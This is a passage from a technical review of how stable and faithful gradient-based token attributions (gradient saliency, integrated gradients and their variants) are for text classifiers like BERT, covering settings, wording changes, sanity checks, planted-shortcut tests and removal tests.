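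In one example, the model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla. It gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On SNLI, where the model classifies the relation between two sentences, the researchers shortened only the second sentence, to an average of 1.5 words. People's accuracy fell from 76% with the full sentences to 28% with the shortened ones when the second sentence followed from the first, and from 76% to 61% when it contradicted the first. The smaller drop for contradictions suggests that the remaining words sometimes carried real information.

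If one or two words can support a confident prediction, we can learn little from correct, confident predictions about how a model uses the other words. Models trained from different seeds could then rely on different words without losing accuracy. This is a conjecture, because Feng and colleagues did not compare seeds. Their models also predate BERT, and only one of their tasks, SNLI, is text classification. The others are answering questions about passages and about images.

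The experiments also show that an explanation can change a lot when the prediction does not. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the removal of a single word that had seemed unimportant. (Here the researchers measured importance by deleting each word in turn.) For gradients, a second-order approximation explains how this is possible. If removing a word changes the embeddings by $\delta$, then

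$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+g\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)\approx g+H\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The score hardly changes if $g\cdot\delta$ is small, but the gradient can still change a great deal if $H\delta$ is large. A new seed changes the weights and not the text, so this formula does not describe it directly, but the same separation is possible: a change that barely moves the score can completely reorder its derivatives.

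## How much do the attributions of a single classifier depend on settings and wording?

The attributions for a fixed classifier and text depend on how a user computes them. Gradient saliency requires choosing a reduction and an output to explain, and IG also requires choosing a baseline input and a number of steps. In published tests, the reduction and the baseline input have made a large difference, while going beyond about 50 steps has made very little. The attributions also depend on the exact wording of the text. Typing errors and synonyms usually change them only slightly, but a deliberate search can find replacement words that keep the label and leave almost no correlation between the old and new scores.

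### The reduction

Zafar and colleagues ranked the tokens with both reductions and ran their deletion test, which measures the percentage of tokens they had to replace before the label changed. Lower is better. For BERT on full film reviews, the result for IG was 39% with the L2 norm but 74% with the dot product. Random scores gave 58%, so IG with the dot product was worse than chance at finding the tokens that the label depended on. Gradient saliency gave 46% with the L2 norm and 60% with the dot product.

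The averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and encoder show a similar pattern:

| Method | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 48% | 62% |
| SmoothGrad | 47% | 60% |
| IG | 44% | 66% |

Random scores needed 62% on average. The dot product did worse than the L2 norm in 46 of the 48 comparisons. The exceptions were gradient saliency and SmoothGrad with DistilBERT on full film reviews.

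With the dot product, IG did worse than random scores in 13 of the 16 combinations. An uninformative score would do about as well as random scores, so this suggests a systematic problem. One possible cause is that IG already multiplies the average gradient by the difference between text and baseline, so taking the dot product of IG's vector with the embedding would multiply by the embedding a second time. For example, if IG gives a token the entries $(0.6, -0.2)$ and its embedding is $(0.5, 2)$, the sum of the entries is 0.4, but the dot product is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$. The token then supports the label according to the sum but counts against it according to the dot product. Zafar and colleagues do not specify which of the two calculations they used for IG.

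Other studies offer only partial support. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) sum the entries of IG's vector, which preserves the sign and completeness. They measure comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top 20% of words. For BERT on full film reviews, the drop was only 0.11 for IG and 0.10 for gradient times input, so signed scores did poorly there too. But for DistilBERT on single sentences, the drop was 0.25 for IG and 0.11 for gradient times input. Sanyal and Ren did not test the L2 norm or random scores, so their results cannot confirm that the L2 norm is better.

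### Logit or probability

Even in a two-class model with a single logit, the choice between logit and probability can reverse IG's ranking of the tokens. Suppose the logit is

$$z = 4\min(x_1,\, 0.5) + 5\max(x_2 - 0.5,\, 0),$$

the text is $(1,1)$ and the baseline input is $(0,0)$. On the first half of the path, only the first word raises the logit, from 0 to 2. On the second half, only the second word does, from 2 to 4.5. IG on the logit therefore gives $(2, 2.5)$, with the second word ahead.

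The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 over the first half of the path and from 0.88 to 0.99 over the second. IG on the probability attributes 0.38 to the first word and 0.11 to the second. Once the probability is close to 1, additional evidence hardly raises it, so words whose effect comes late on the path receive small attributions.

Both results are correct. Attributions for the probability show which words made the classifier confident, while attributions for the logit also count evidence that came after it was already confident. Comparing two classifiers or two studies therefore requires using the same target for both.

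### The baseline input

By completeness, changing the baseline input changes the total that the attributions must add up to, and it can also change their signs. For example, a linear classifier might add up one contribution per token, with contributions of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for a three-token text. If the baseline consists of zero vectors, these are also the attributions. If the baseline instead repeats a token that contributes 0.3, the attributions are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. The order is the same, but the second token now counts against the label. In a non-linear network, the order can change as well, because the path from the new baseline to the input passes through different points.

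Several baselines are in use, and none is clearly neutral:

- Zero vectors contain no information in a numerical sense, but the network never learned to treat them as an empty text.
- The unknown-word token, which Zafar and colleagues used, is rare in BERT's training data because the tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into known pieces.
- The padding token fills short texts up to a common length, and the network normally ignores it.
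- The mask token takes the place of hidden words in pretraining, when the network learns to guess them.
- The average of all embeddings lies in the middle of the vocabulary but generally belongs to no word.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, compared the padding token with the mask token as baselines for DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT on three film-review datasets. He prefers the mask token because the embedding of an untrained padding token could be close to some words and far from others, whereas training should place the mask token about equally close to all of them.

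The mask token gave better results than padding in all nine combinations of model and dataset. IG's average comprehensiveness rose from 0.19 with padding to 0.39 with masks. On full film reviews with DistilBERT, it rose from 0.19 to 0.53.

Such a comparison is fair only if the test stays the same. Gradient times input is a check on this, because it uses no baseline and should score the same in both sets of results. Its average comprehensiveness was almost identical, at 0.086 and 0.085. But its log-odds score, another of Enguehard's measures, changed from −0.45 to −0.26 for BERT on film-review sentences. The log-odds test evidently changed along with the baseline, so comprehensiveness is the safer measure here.

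Enguehard did not test the other baselines or report how many top tokens the padding and mask versions share. The doubling of comprehensiveness implies that the two versions often highlight different words, but it doesn't show how often.

### The number of steps

The completeness gap is the sum of the attributions minus the actual change in output. It measures the error in the total when IG uses too few steps. For example, suppose a classifier outputs the probability $p = \sigma(15x_1 + 5x_2 - 10)$, the text is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The probability rises from nearly 0 at the baseline to nearly 1 at the text, and the exact attributions are 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

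| Steps | First word | Second word | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Two steps are far too few, because one of the two points falls exactly where the probability rises fastest. But the first word's attribution is three times the second's in every row, so even a large gap does not necessarily change the ranking.

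A gap of zero does not guarantee correct attributions either. Take the score $4\min(x_1, 0.25) + 4\max(x_2 - 0.75, 0)$ with the same text and baseline. The first word raises the score only on the first quarter of the path, and the second word only on the last quarter. The exact attributions are $(1,1)$. With two steps, IG evaluates the gradient at the middle and the end of the path and gives $(0,2)$. The sum is correct, so the gap is zero, but the first word's attribution has been wrongly assigned to the second. With 50 steps, the result is $(0.96, 1.04)$. A safer check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores still change.

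Enguehard increased the number of integrated gradients steps from 50 to 250 for BERT on film-review sentences. The average gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. He does not specify whether the output is a probability or a logit. A gap of 0.304 would be very large for a probability, which can change by at most 1, but might be minor for a logit.

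Sanyal and Ren follow Sundararajan and colleagues in accepting an average gap of up to 5% of the output change. This limit is a reasonable minimum requirement, and it matters more when reporting the size of the scores than when only highlighting the top words. Zafar and colleagues used 50 steps, the default in the attribution library Captum, but did not report the gap.

### Paths that pass closer to real words

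Only about 30,000 points in BERT's embedding space correspond to tokens in its vocabulary, and IG's straight path generally misses them between its two ends. IG therefore uses gradients at points that the network never received as inputs in training. IG also blends all the tokens with the baseline at the same time, so halfway along the path every token's embedding is midway between its original value and the baseline.

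Sanyal and Ren measure how far a path strays from real words with the word-approximation error, the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. Their method, Discretized IG, reduces this distance by bending the path towards real words:

1. Among the nearest neighbours of the current word, choose one as an anchor. One version picks the neighbour that requires the smallest correction in the next step, and another picks the one with the most entries that require none.
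2. Correct every entry of the anchor's embedding that lies outside the range between the original word and the baseline. This ensures that each entry moves steadily in one direction along the path.
3. Use the corrected vector as the next point, and repeat from the anchor.

For DistilBERT on film-review sentences, the word-approximation error fell to 0.227, from 0.344 with the straight path. The error stayed above zero because the correction moves the points away from the anchor words again.

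Besides comprehensiveness, Sanyal and Ren measured log-odds and sufficiency, and lower is better for both. Log-odds is the average change in the logarithm of the predicted class's probability when padding replaces the top 20% of words. Sufficiency is the average drop in that probability when only the top 20% of words remain. With BERT on full film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.11 for IG and 0.22 for the better version of Discretized IG. Sanyal and Ren report that Discretized IG outperformed all the competing methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, with RoBERTa on full film reviews as the exception.

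The claim that this holds for every measure is too strong, because the paper's tables contain further exceptions. For example, GradientSHAP, a related method that estimates Shapley values from gradients, scored better on sufficiency than Discretized IG with BERT on film-review sentences.

Annotators ranked explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets by how well they justified the prediction, and preferred Discretized IG to IG. This preference is evidence that Discretized IG's explanations are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful to the classifier.

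It is also unclear whether closeness to real words causes the improvement. The correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations. When Sanyal and Ren chose the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, log-odds for DistilBERT on full film reviews was −0.83, compared with −0.45 for IG and −0.88 for the best version of Discretized IG. About 90% of the improvement therefore did not depend on choosing similar words.

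Enguehard's results cast further doubt on the explanation. The table shows the average comprehensiveness over his nine combinations:

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (no baseline) | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| IG | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| Discretized IG | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Sequential IG | 0.393 | 0.413 |

Discretized IG is better than IG on average when the baseline is the padding token, as Sanyal and Ren found, but IG is better in all nine combinations when the baseline is the mask token. IG with the mask token also beats Discretized IG with the padding token in all nine, so a user would gain more from changing the baseline token than from changing the path.

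Sequential IG, Enguehard's own method, computes each token's attribution separately, using the text with only that token masked as the baseline. The rest of the sentence stays intact, which avoids inputs in which every word is partly masked. The method is also less sensitive to the choice of baseline token, and it did better than IG with masks in seven of the nine combinations.

However, completeness now applies to each token separately:

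$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(\bar x^{\,i}).$$

The left side is the token's score before a final rescaling that does not affect the ranking. The right side is the drop in output when the mask token replaces that one token. With an exact integral, Sequential IG therefore ranks tokens in the same order as masking each one once. Masking requires only one forward pass per token and no gradients. Enguehard did not compare his method with this simpler one. His version computes a whole IG path for every word, which took around five days for 2,000 full film reviews with BERT.

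Sequential IG also shares a weakness with deleting words one at a time. For the saturated toy classifier $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, it gives $(0,0)$ where IG gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its good results on comprehensiveness are less surprising because that measure also removes words and records the drop in probability.

A later variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), places evenly spaced points on the straight line, looks for a real word near each of them, and then corrects the entries that do not move steadily towards the baseline. Enguehard had already argued that this correction is unnecessary, because one can approximate the integral along a path whose entries go back and forth.

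### Disagreement between methods

Switching to another attribution method can change the ranking of the tokens more than any of these settings. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared IG with several other methods on DistilBERT, using the padding token as the baseline. They fine-tuned three models with different seeds per dataset and explained 500 texts with each. For every pair of methods, they computed Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

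$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of tokens in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings average 0. The table shows IG's agreement with four other methods:

| Dataset | Grad-SHAP | DeepLIFT | LIME | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
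| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Grad-SHAP is another name for GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) compares each unit's activation for the text with its activation for a baseline. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. A $\tau$ of 0.05 means that two methods put 52.5% of the token pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while a $\tau$ of 0.50 means that they agree on 75%.

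Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of tokens equally, so it overstates the disagreement for a user who sees only the top words. Suppose two methods agree completely on the top five of 20 tokens and order the other 15 at random. Then 85 of the 190 pairs have the same order in both rankings, and the other 105 contribute zero on average, so the expected $\tau$ is $85/190 \approx 0.45$. IG and Grad-SHAP could therefore highlight the same words in most texts and still have a $\tau$ of 0.5, but a $\tau$ of 0.05 is too low to explain this way.

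Some of the disagreement probably comes from poor methods rather than from several equally good explanations of the same classifier. Enguehard calls both DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP approximations of IG, but on SST-2 DeepLIFT's ranking was almost unrelated to IG's. In Sanyal and Ren's experiment with DistilBERT on full film reviews, removing the 20% of words that DeepLIFT ranked highest slightly raised the probability of the predicted class, although removing important words should lower it. A method that fails this badly on a model cannot be used as a standard for judging other methods on that model.

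Agreement was much higher on an LSTM-based model than on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention weights by how well they correlate with other methods, because no method has been established as a reference. The same argument applies to IG and gradient saliency, because low agreement shows that at least one method is wrong or measures something different, but not which one. Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether the explanations match human intuition for the particular use, which would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

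### Replacing words while keeping the label

Gradients can also change sharply between two texts that a reader would consider nearly the same. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) searched for word substitutions that change the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In one film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage". The probability of the positive class remained 0.99, but the Pearson correlation between IG's scores for the two versions was below 0.2.

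The second-order approximation for removed words also applies to replaced words, so replacing a word can change the gradient a lot while barely changing the score.

The researchers ran the test on five datasets with six kinds of network, including BERT and RoBERTa. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* reports that the search lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did for every dataset, network and explanation method. No network was clearly more robust than the others under gradient saliency or IG. Substitutions found for one network or method also worked on others, though less well. In some of these cases, replacing about 10% of the words lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random synonyms did.

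The results alone do not support the paper's conclusion that the explanations lack faithfulness, because a classifier can give the same label while processing the text differently. Many of the substitutions also change the meaning. In a news text about an American military base in Romania, "rumsfeld" became "clinton", and "avowed" for "said" and "cinematographic" for "movie" were among the most common replacements. A classifier may well process such words differently, and a faithful explanation should then change. A sentence encoder scored the similarity between the original and altered texts above 0.7 in most cases, which leaves room for substantial differences in meaning.

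Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, address this problem by dividing the change in the attributions by the change in the text:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s} \frac{\tfrac12\,(1 - r)}{d(\tilde s, s)}.$$

Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the attributions of the original text $s$ and those of the altered text $\tilde s$, and $d$ is the distance between the texts, for example in meaning. The maximum covers nearby texts with the same label. A high $k$ means that a small change in the text can change the explanation a lot.

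In one example, "press the delete key" became "hit the delete key". The probability of the negative class fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the attributions was −0.05, and $k$ was 30. The earlier method had produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6 and a $k$ of only 1.1. The "hit" example is much more worrying because the two sentences mean the same thing, but it is also an extreme case, since the replaced word is a quarter of the sentence. In a longer sports report, the correlation fell to 0.02, but one of the changes, from "streak" to "steelers", altered the meaning.

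For most combinations of network, dataset and explanation method, the new search gave values of $k$ 30% to 50% higher than the earlier ones when the researchers measured distance by meaning. When they measured it by how much less natural the altered text was, as scored by a language model, the values were 50% to 150% higher. The first experiments therefore underestimated how sensitive attributions can be. Both searches try only some of the possible substitutions, so the true maximum could be higher.

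### Typing errors, synonyms and masked words

A worst case matters if someone wants to manipulate an explanation, but it shows little about the effect of ordinary variation in wording. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) tested seven kinds of noise without searching for the text changes that would most disrupt the attributions. The noise included synonyms, typos from hitting a neighbouring key, letters replaced by digits ("w311" for "well"), and words replaced by the mask token. They used BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT-350M for sentiment classification and hate-speech detection.

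Robustness was measured by correlating the attributions of the original text with those of a version in which 5% of the words had been altered. Synonyms and typing errors generally had small effects on the attributions, while masks and digits had larger ones. The types of noise that reduced accuracy most also tended to change the attributions most. A faithful method should behave this way, because its explanation should change when the model processes the text differently.

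The evidence on synonyms is weaker than on the other kinds of noise. The researchers could find replacements for only about 16% of the words in one sentiment dataset and 18% in the other. The first dataset also had only 62 test sentences.

On BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, IG was more robust than SmoothGrad, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass. On GPT-2 and OPT-350M, SmoothGrad was more robust than IG. The comparison did not include plain gradient saliency. IG's robustness may be because the paths for the original and the altered text start from the same baseline input, so the gradients near the start are almost the same and only those further along can differ much. This would not explain why SmoothGrad was more robust on GPT-2 and OPT-350M.

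IG was more robust to noise than SmoothGrad on BERT and RoBERTa, but it was less stable between seeds in Zafar and colleagues' experiments. A shared baseline helps when the network stays the same, but a new seed can change the gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

The classifier's uncertainty was not a reliable warning of a poor explanation either. Marjanović and colleagues compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important. On film-review sentences with noise, agreement with the human markings was slightly worse when the classifier was more uncertain. On tweets and hate speech, agreement was better when uncertainty was higher, and the correlation between the two reached about 0.57 for texts without noise. The researchers suggest that models trained on noisy text may be better at finding the important words when they are uncertain. But agreement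 with human markings measures plausibility, so the experiment doesn't show whether uncertainty predicts how faithful an explanation is.

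## Do the highlighted words matter to the classifier?

Agreement between seeds cannot show whether the highlighted words matter to the classifier. A rule that ignores the classifier can give perfectly stable highlights. Faithful highlights can also differ between seeds if the classifiers rely on different words, as in the example of the two models with "deft" and "gripping".

Researchers use three kinds of test to check whether the highlighted words matter to the classifier. They randomise the model's weights to see whether the attributions depend on what the model learned. They plant words with a known effect in the training data and check whether the method highlights them. They also remove words and see how the prediction changes.

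### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the first test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) describes how Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attributions. They also trained classifiers on randomised labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change in both cases, but most gradient-based methods kept highlighting the outlines in the image. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods are inadequate for explaining models.

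Kokhlikyan and colleagues blame the last step of IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. This difference does not depend on the weights. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel scores zero whatever its gradient, so the shapes in the picture remain visible even when the gradients are random. The researchers compared IG with and without the multiplication on Inception, an image classifier. After they randomised three layers, only the maps made without the multiplication looked random. Structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, was about half as high without the multiplication.

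However, Spearman's rank correlation fell to nearly zero as soon as they randomised the last layer, with or without the multiplication. So whether IG on images passes the test depends on the measure used.

For text, they fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentences and randomised each layer ten times. They compared the attributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if all the signs are reversed. The median similarity was close to zero with and without the multiplication, so the result for images did not hold for text.

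This is probably because a token's score is a sum of hundreds of products, many of which cancel. If the entries of a random gradient are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum for token $i$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma \lVert x_i - x'_i \rVert$. Tokens far from the baseline still tend to get scores of larger magnitude, but the signs are random.

Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with Zafar and colleagues' finding that a random head left much of the ranking intact. Zafar and colleagues kept the trained encoder and used the L2 norm, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised the encoder too and kept the signs. A median near zero also doesn't prove that the highlighted words changed. If a random head reversed every sign in five of the ten trials and none in the other five, the similarities would be −1 and 1 with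 a median of 0, although the same words had the largest absolute scores every time. Kokhlikyan and colleagues do report that rank correlations varied more for text than for images. Comparing absolute scores would settle the question, as would testing more than their ten sentences.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A program that drew random scores, with the model's weights as its seed, would pass it easily.

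### Planting words with a known effect

To find out whether a method highlights the right words, one has to know which words those are. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting shortcuts, simple rules that determine the label, in three datasets: film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a new token "#0" that always means label 0.
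2. Copy some texts from the dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. Add these texts to the training data, which makes it 20% larger, and build a test set in which every text contains a shortcut.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier is almost always right on the shortcut texts and that the second does no better than chance.
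5. Rank the tokens of the shortcut texts with each attribution method.
6. Measure how many of the top tokens are shortcut tokens.

The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token shortcut, "#0" or "#1" alone determines the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier had to learn the combination.

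In the step 4 check, the BERT classifiers trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data, so they had learned the shortcut. Their accuracy on ordinary texts was at most 0.6 points lower, so they had also learned the real task.

The eight IG configurations combined two targets (the logit or the probability), two baselines (zero vectors or a special token) and two step counts (100 or 1,000). The special token was the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets, where precision is the share of the top one or two tokens that belong to the shortcut. The IG rows use 100 steps.

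| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| IG: logit, zero vectors | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IG: probability, zero vectors | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
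| IG: logit, special token | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| IG: probability, special token | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, gradient saliency with the L2 norm found nearly all the planted tokens, but even the best version of integrated gradients (IG) missed many. On the LSTM, IG did better than gradient saliency. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

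A precision of about 0.5 on a two-token shortcut often means that the method found one token and missed the other. On full film reviews with the token-in-context shortcut, a user would have had to read 110 places down the best IG version's ranking, on average, to find both tokens, compared with two places for gradient saliency. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped IG. The researchers also tried the padding token as a baseline for BERT, but it was usually worse than the mask token, with a precision of 0.14 for ordered pairs in film-review sentences.

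One pattern in the table needs an explanation. On BERT, IG with zero vectors has exactly the same precision as gradient times input, whatever the target. The cause could be layer normalisation, which BERT applies to each token's vector before the first layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by a positive number $\alpha$ therefore has no effect on the output, and differentiating gives

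$$f(\alpha x) = f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla f(x).$$

Every point on the path from zero vectors to the text is such a multiple. The gradient at each point is therefore a multiple of the gradient at the text, so IG ranks the tokens in the same order as gradient times input, for any number of steps. The output changes only at the zero point, which the sum over steps never includes.

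The same property would also explain why gradient times input does so badly on BERT. Scaling a single token's vector does not change the output either, so $g_i \cdot x_i$ should be zero for every token, and the ranking would be mostly rounding error. This assumes the researchers took derivatives with respect to the vectors that enter the normalisation, which they do not specify. If they did, the completeness check would have revealed the problem, because the attributions would sum to almost zero even though the output changed.

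The good result for gradient saliency has limits too. All the numbers come from one trained model per condition, so another seed might give a different precision. The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary, and their embeddings had no pretraining. Gradient saliency might rank such tokens highly even if they had no effect on the label. Inserting a new token that never affects the label would test this, but the paper reports no such control. Finally, a single decisive token is easier to find than many words in a review that each contribute a little.

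The result is also consistent with the random-head test, in which gradient saliency did worst. If fine-tuning has made the encoder respond strongly to "#0", the L2 norm can rank that token first even with a random head. This ranking is useful for finding a shortcut, but it does not show which label the shortcut supports.

### Removing words

Removal tests need no planted words, so they work on any classifier. But a text with several words missing, or replaced by unknown-word tokens, is unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may therefore change mainly because the input is unusual, rather than because the removed words mattered.

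Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, ran the same deletion test as Zafar and colleagues on BERT and RoBERTa, using IG to rank the tokens. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens until the label changed. Their fidelity score is one minus the average share of tokens they had to replace, and a text whose label never changes scores zero.

In one case, BERT gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. IG ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and replacing all three lowered the probability to 72%. Replacing more tokens raised it again, to 95% when only "words" was left. The label never changed, so the explanation got the worst possible score, even though it had identified the words whose replacement lowered the probability most.

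On Wikipedia comments, the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers performed almost equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 90.3 and 90.7. But fidelity was 0.30 for BERT and 0.12 for RoBERTa, mainly because RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. To produce these totals, the remaining comments must have an average fidelity of about 0.84 for RoBERTa and 0.33 for BERT. So when RoBERTa's label did change, it changed after far fewer replacements than BERT's. The comparison between the two models therefore depends almost entirely on how one counts the comments whose label never changes.

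About 91% of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so a classifier is usually right to keep labeling it harmless. Crothers and colleagues point out that removing words can resemble an adversarial attack, a small edit designed to make a model fail. In a news text about a recall vote in Venezuela, BERT changed its label from world news to business news both when an attack replaced "vote" with "election" and when the removal test hid "vote", although neither edit changed the topic.

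Retraining a model on adversarial texts greatly changed the fidelity scores of its IG attributions. For BERT on a dataset of online comments, fidelity on ordinary texts rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.81, depending on the type of attack in the training data.

The researchers compared the encoder's vectors for masked and unmasked texts to show that masked texts are unusual. The two groups moved further apart as the researchers masked more tokens, and on film-review sentences, masking two tokens was enough to separate them visibly. This supports their claim that the model is extrapolating, though it doesn't prove that its predictions on masked texts are arbitrary. They conclude that removal tests can compare explanation methods on one model but should not rank different models. Even comparisons on one model are somewhat doubtful, because a method can score well by picking words whose absence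 confuses the classifier.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose to solve the problem by regularly showing the model texts with masked tokens during training. The model then learns how to treat a missing word, which makes the effect of masking meaningful. They also argue that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, whereas users usually want to know what happens if a word disappears. The two effects match only if the model is roughly linear between the original input and the one without the word. The paper presents a language model that the researchers' own company, Guide Labs, built on these ideas. Its argument against gradients is based on earlier work and includes no new test.

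Removal tests also favour methods designed around removal. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce attributions and compared it with eight other methods on film reviews and news. They ranked the nine methods on ten measures, all based on removing or inserting parts of the input, and averaged each method's ranks. A lower rank is better, and 5 is the middle.

| Method | Film reviews, LSTM | Film reviews, transformer | News, LSTM | News, transformer |
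|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| IG | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Gradient saliency | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

DeepFaith's first place is unsurprising because Guo and colleagues trained it to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. Occlusion, which removes one piece at a time, did equally well on news. The settings also put some competitors at a disadvantage. LIME and KernelSHAP used only ten altered texts each, though LIME needed about 1,000 to do well in the planted-shortcut tests, and IG used 20 steps and a zero baseline. The comparison between IG and gradient saliency is the usable result. The two ranked close together near the middle in three of the four cases. Neither transformer was a pretrained model like BERT.

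### Comparing the highlighted words with random ones

Removing almost any words will damage a text, so a large drop in probability means little without a comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random selections of the same size. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, remove the rest, and calculate how much of the original prediction survives:

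$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $s$ is the prediction score, $x$ is the full text, $x^r$ is the text with only the selected tokens, and $\emptyset$ is the empty text. In the paper's example, the score is 0.78 for "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 for an empty text. The two selected words therefore preserve $0.22/0.28 \approx 79\%$ of the full text's increase over the empty-text score.

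They repeat this with 50 random selections. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, averaged over up to 500 texts. A useless explanation should score about 50%.

The tests cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These are general models that answer a prompt such as "Classify sentiment", so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned classifiers. For gradient attributions on English texts, the win rates varied widely:

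| Dataset | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 40.5% | 56.0% | 5 of 7 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 42.6% | 91.4% | 2 of 7 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 29.5% | 97.2% | 2 of 7 |
| AG News (news topics) | 39.1% | 60.7% | 5 of 7 |

In 14 of the 28 combinations, the gradient's choice of words was worse than random selection on average. Four of these 14 are within three points of 50%, though, which is about the variation expected by chance with 500 texts. Ties also count against the explanation. If one token is selected from a five-token sentence, even a random explanation would beat random selection only 40% of the time, because both would pick the same token one time in five.

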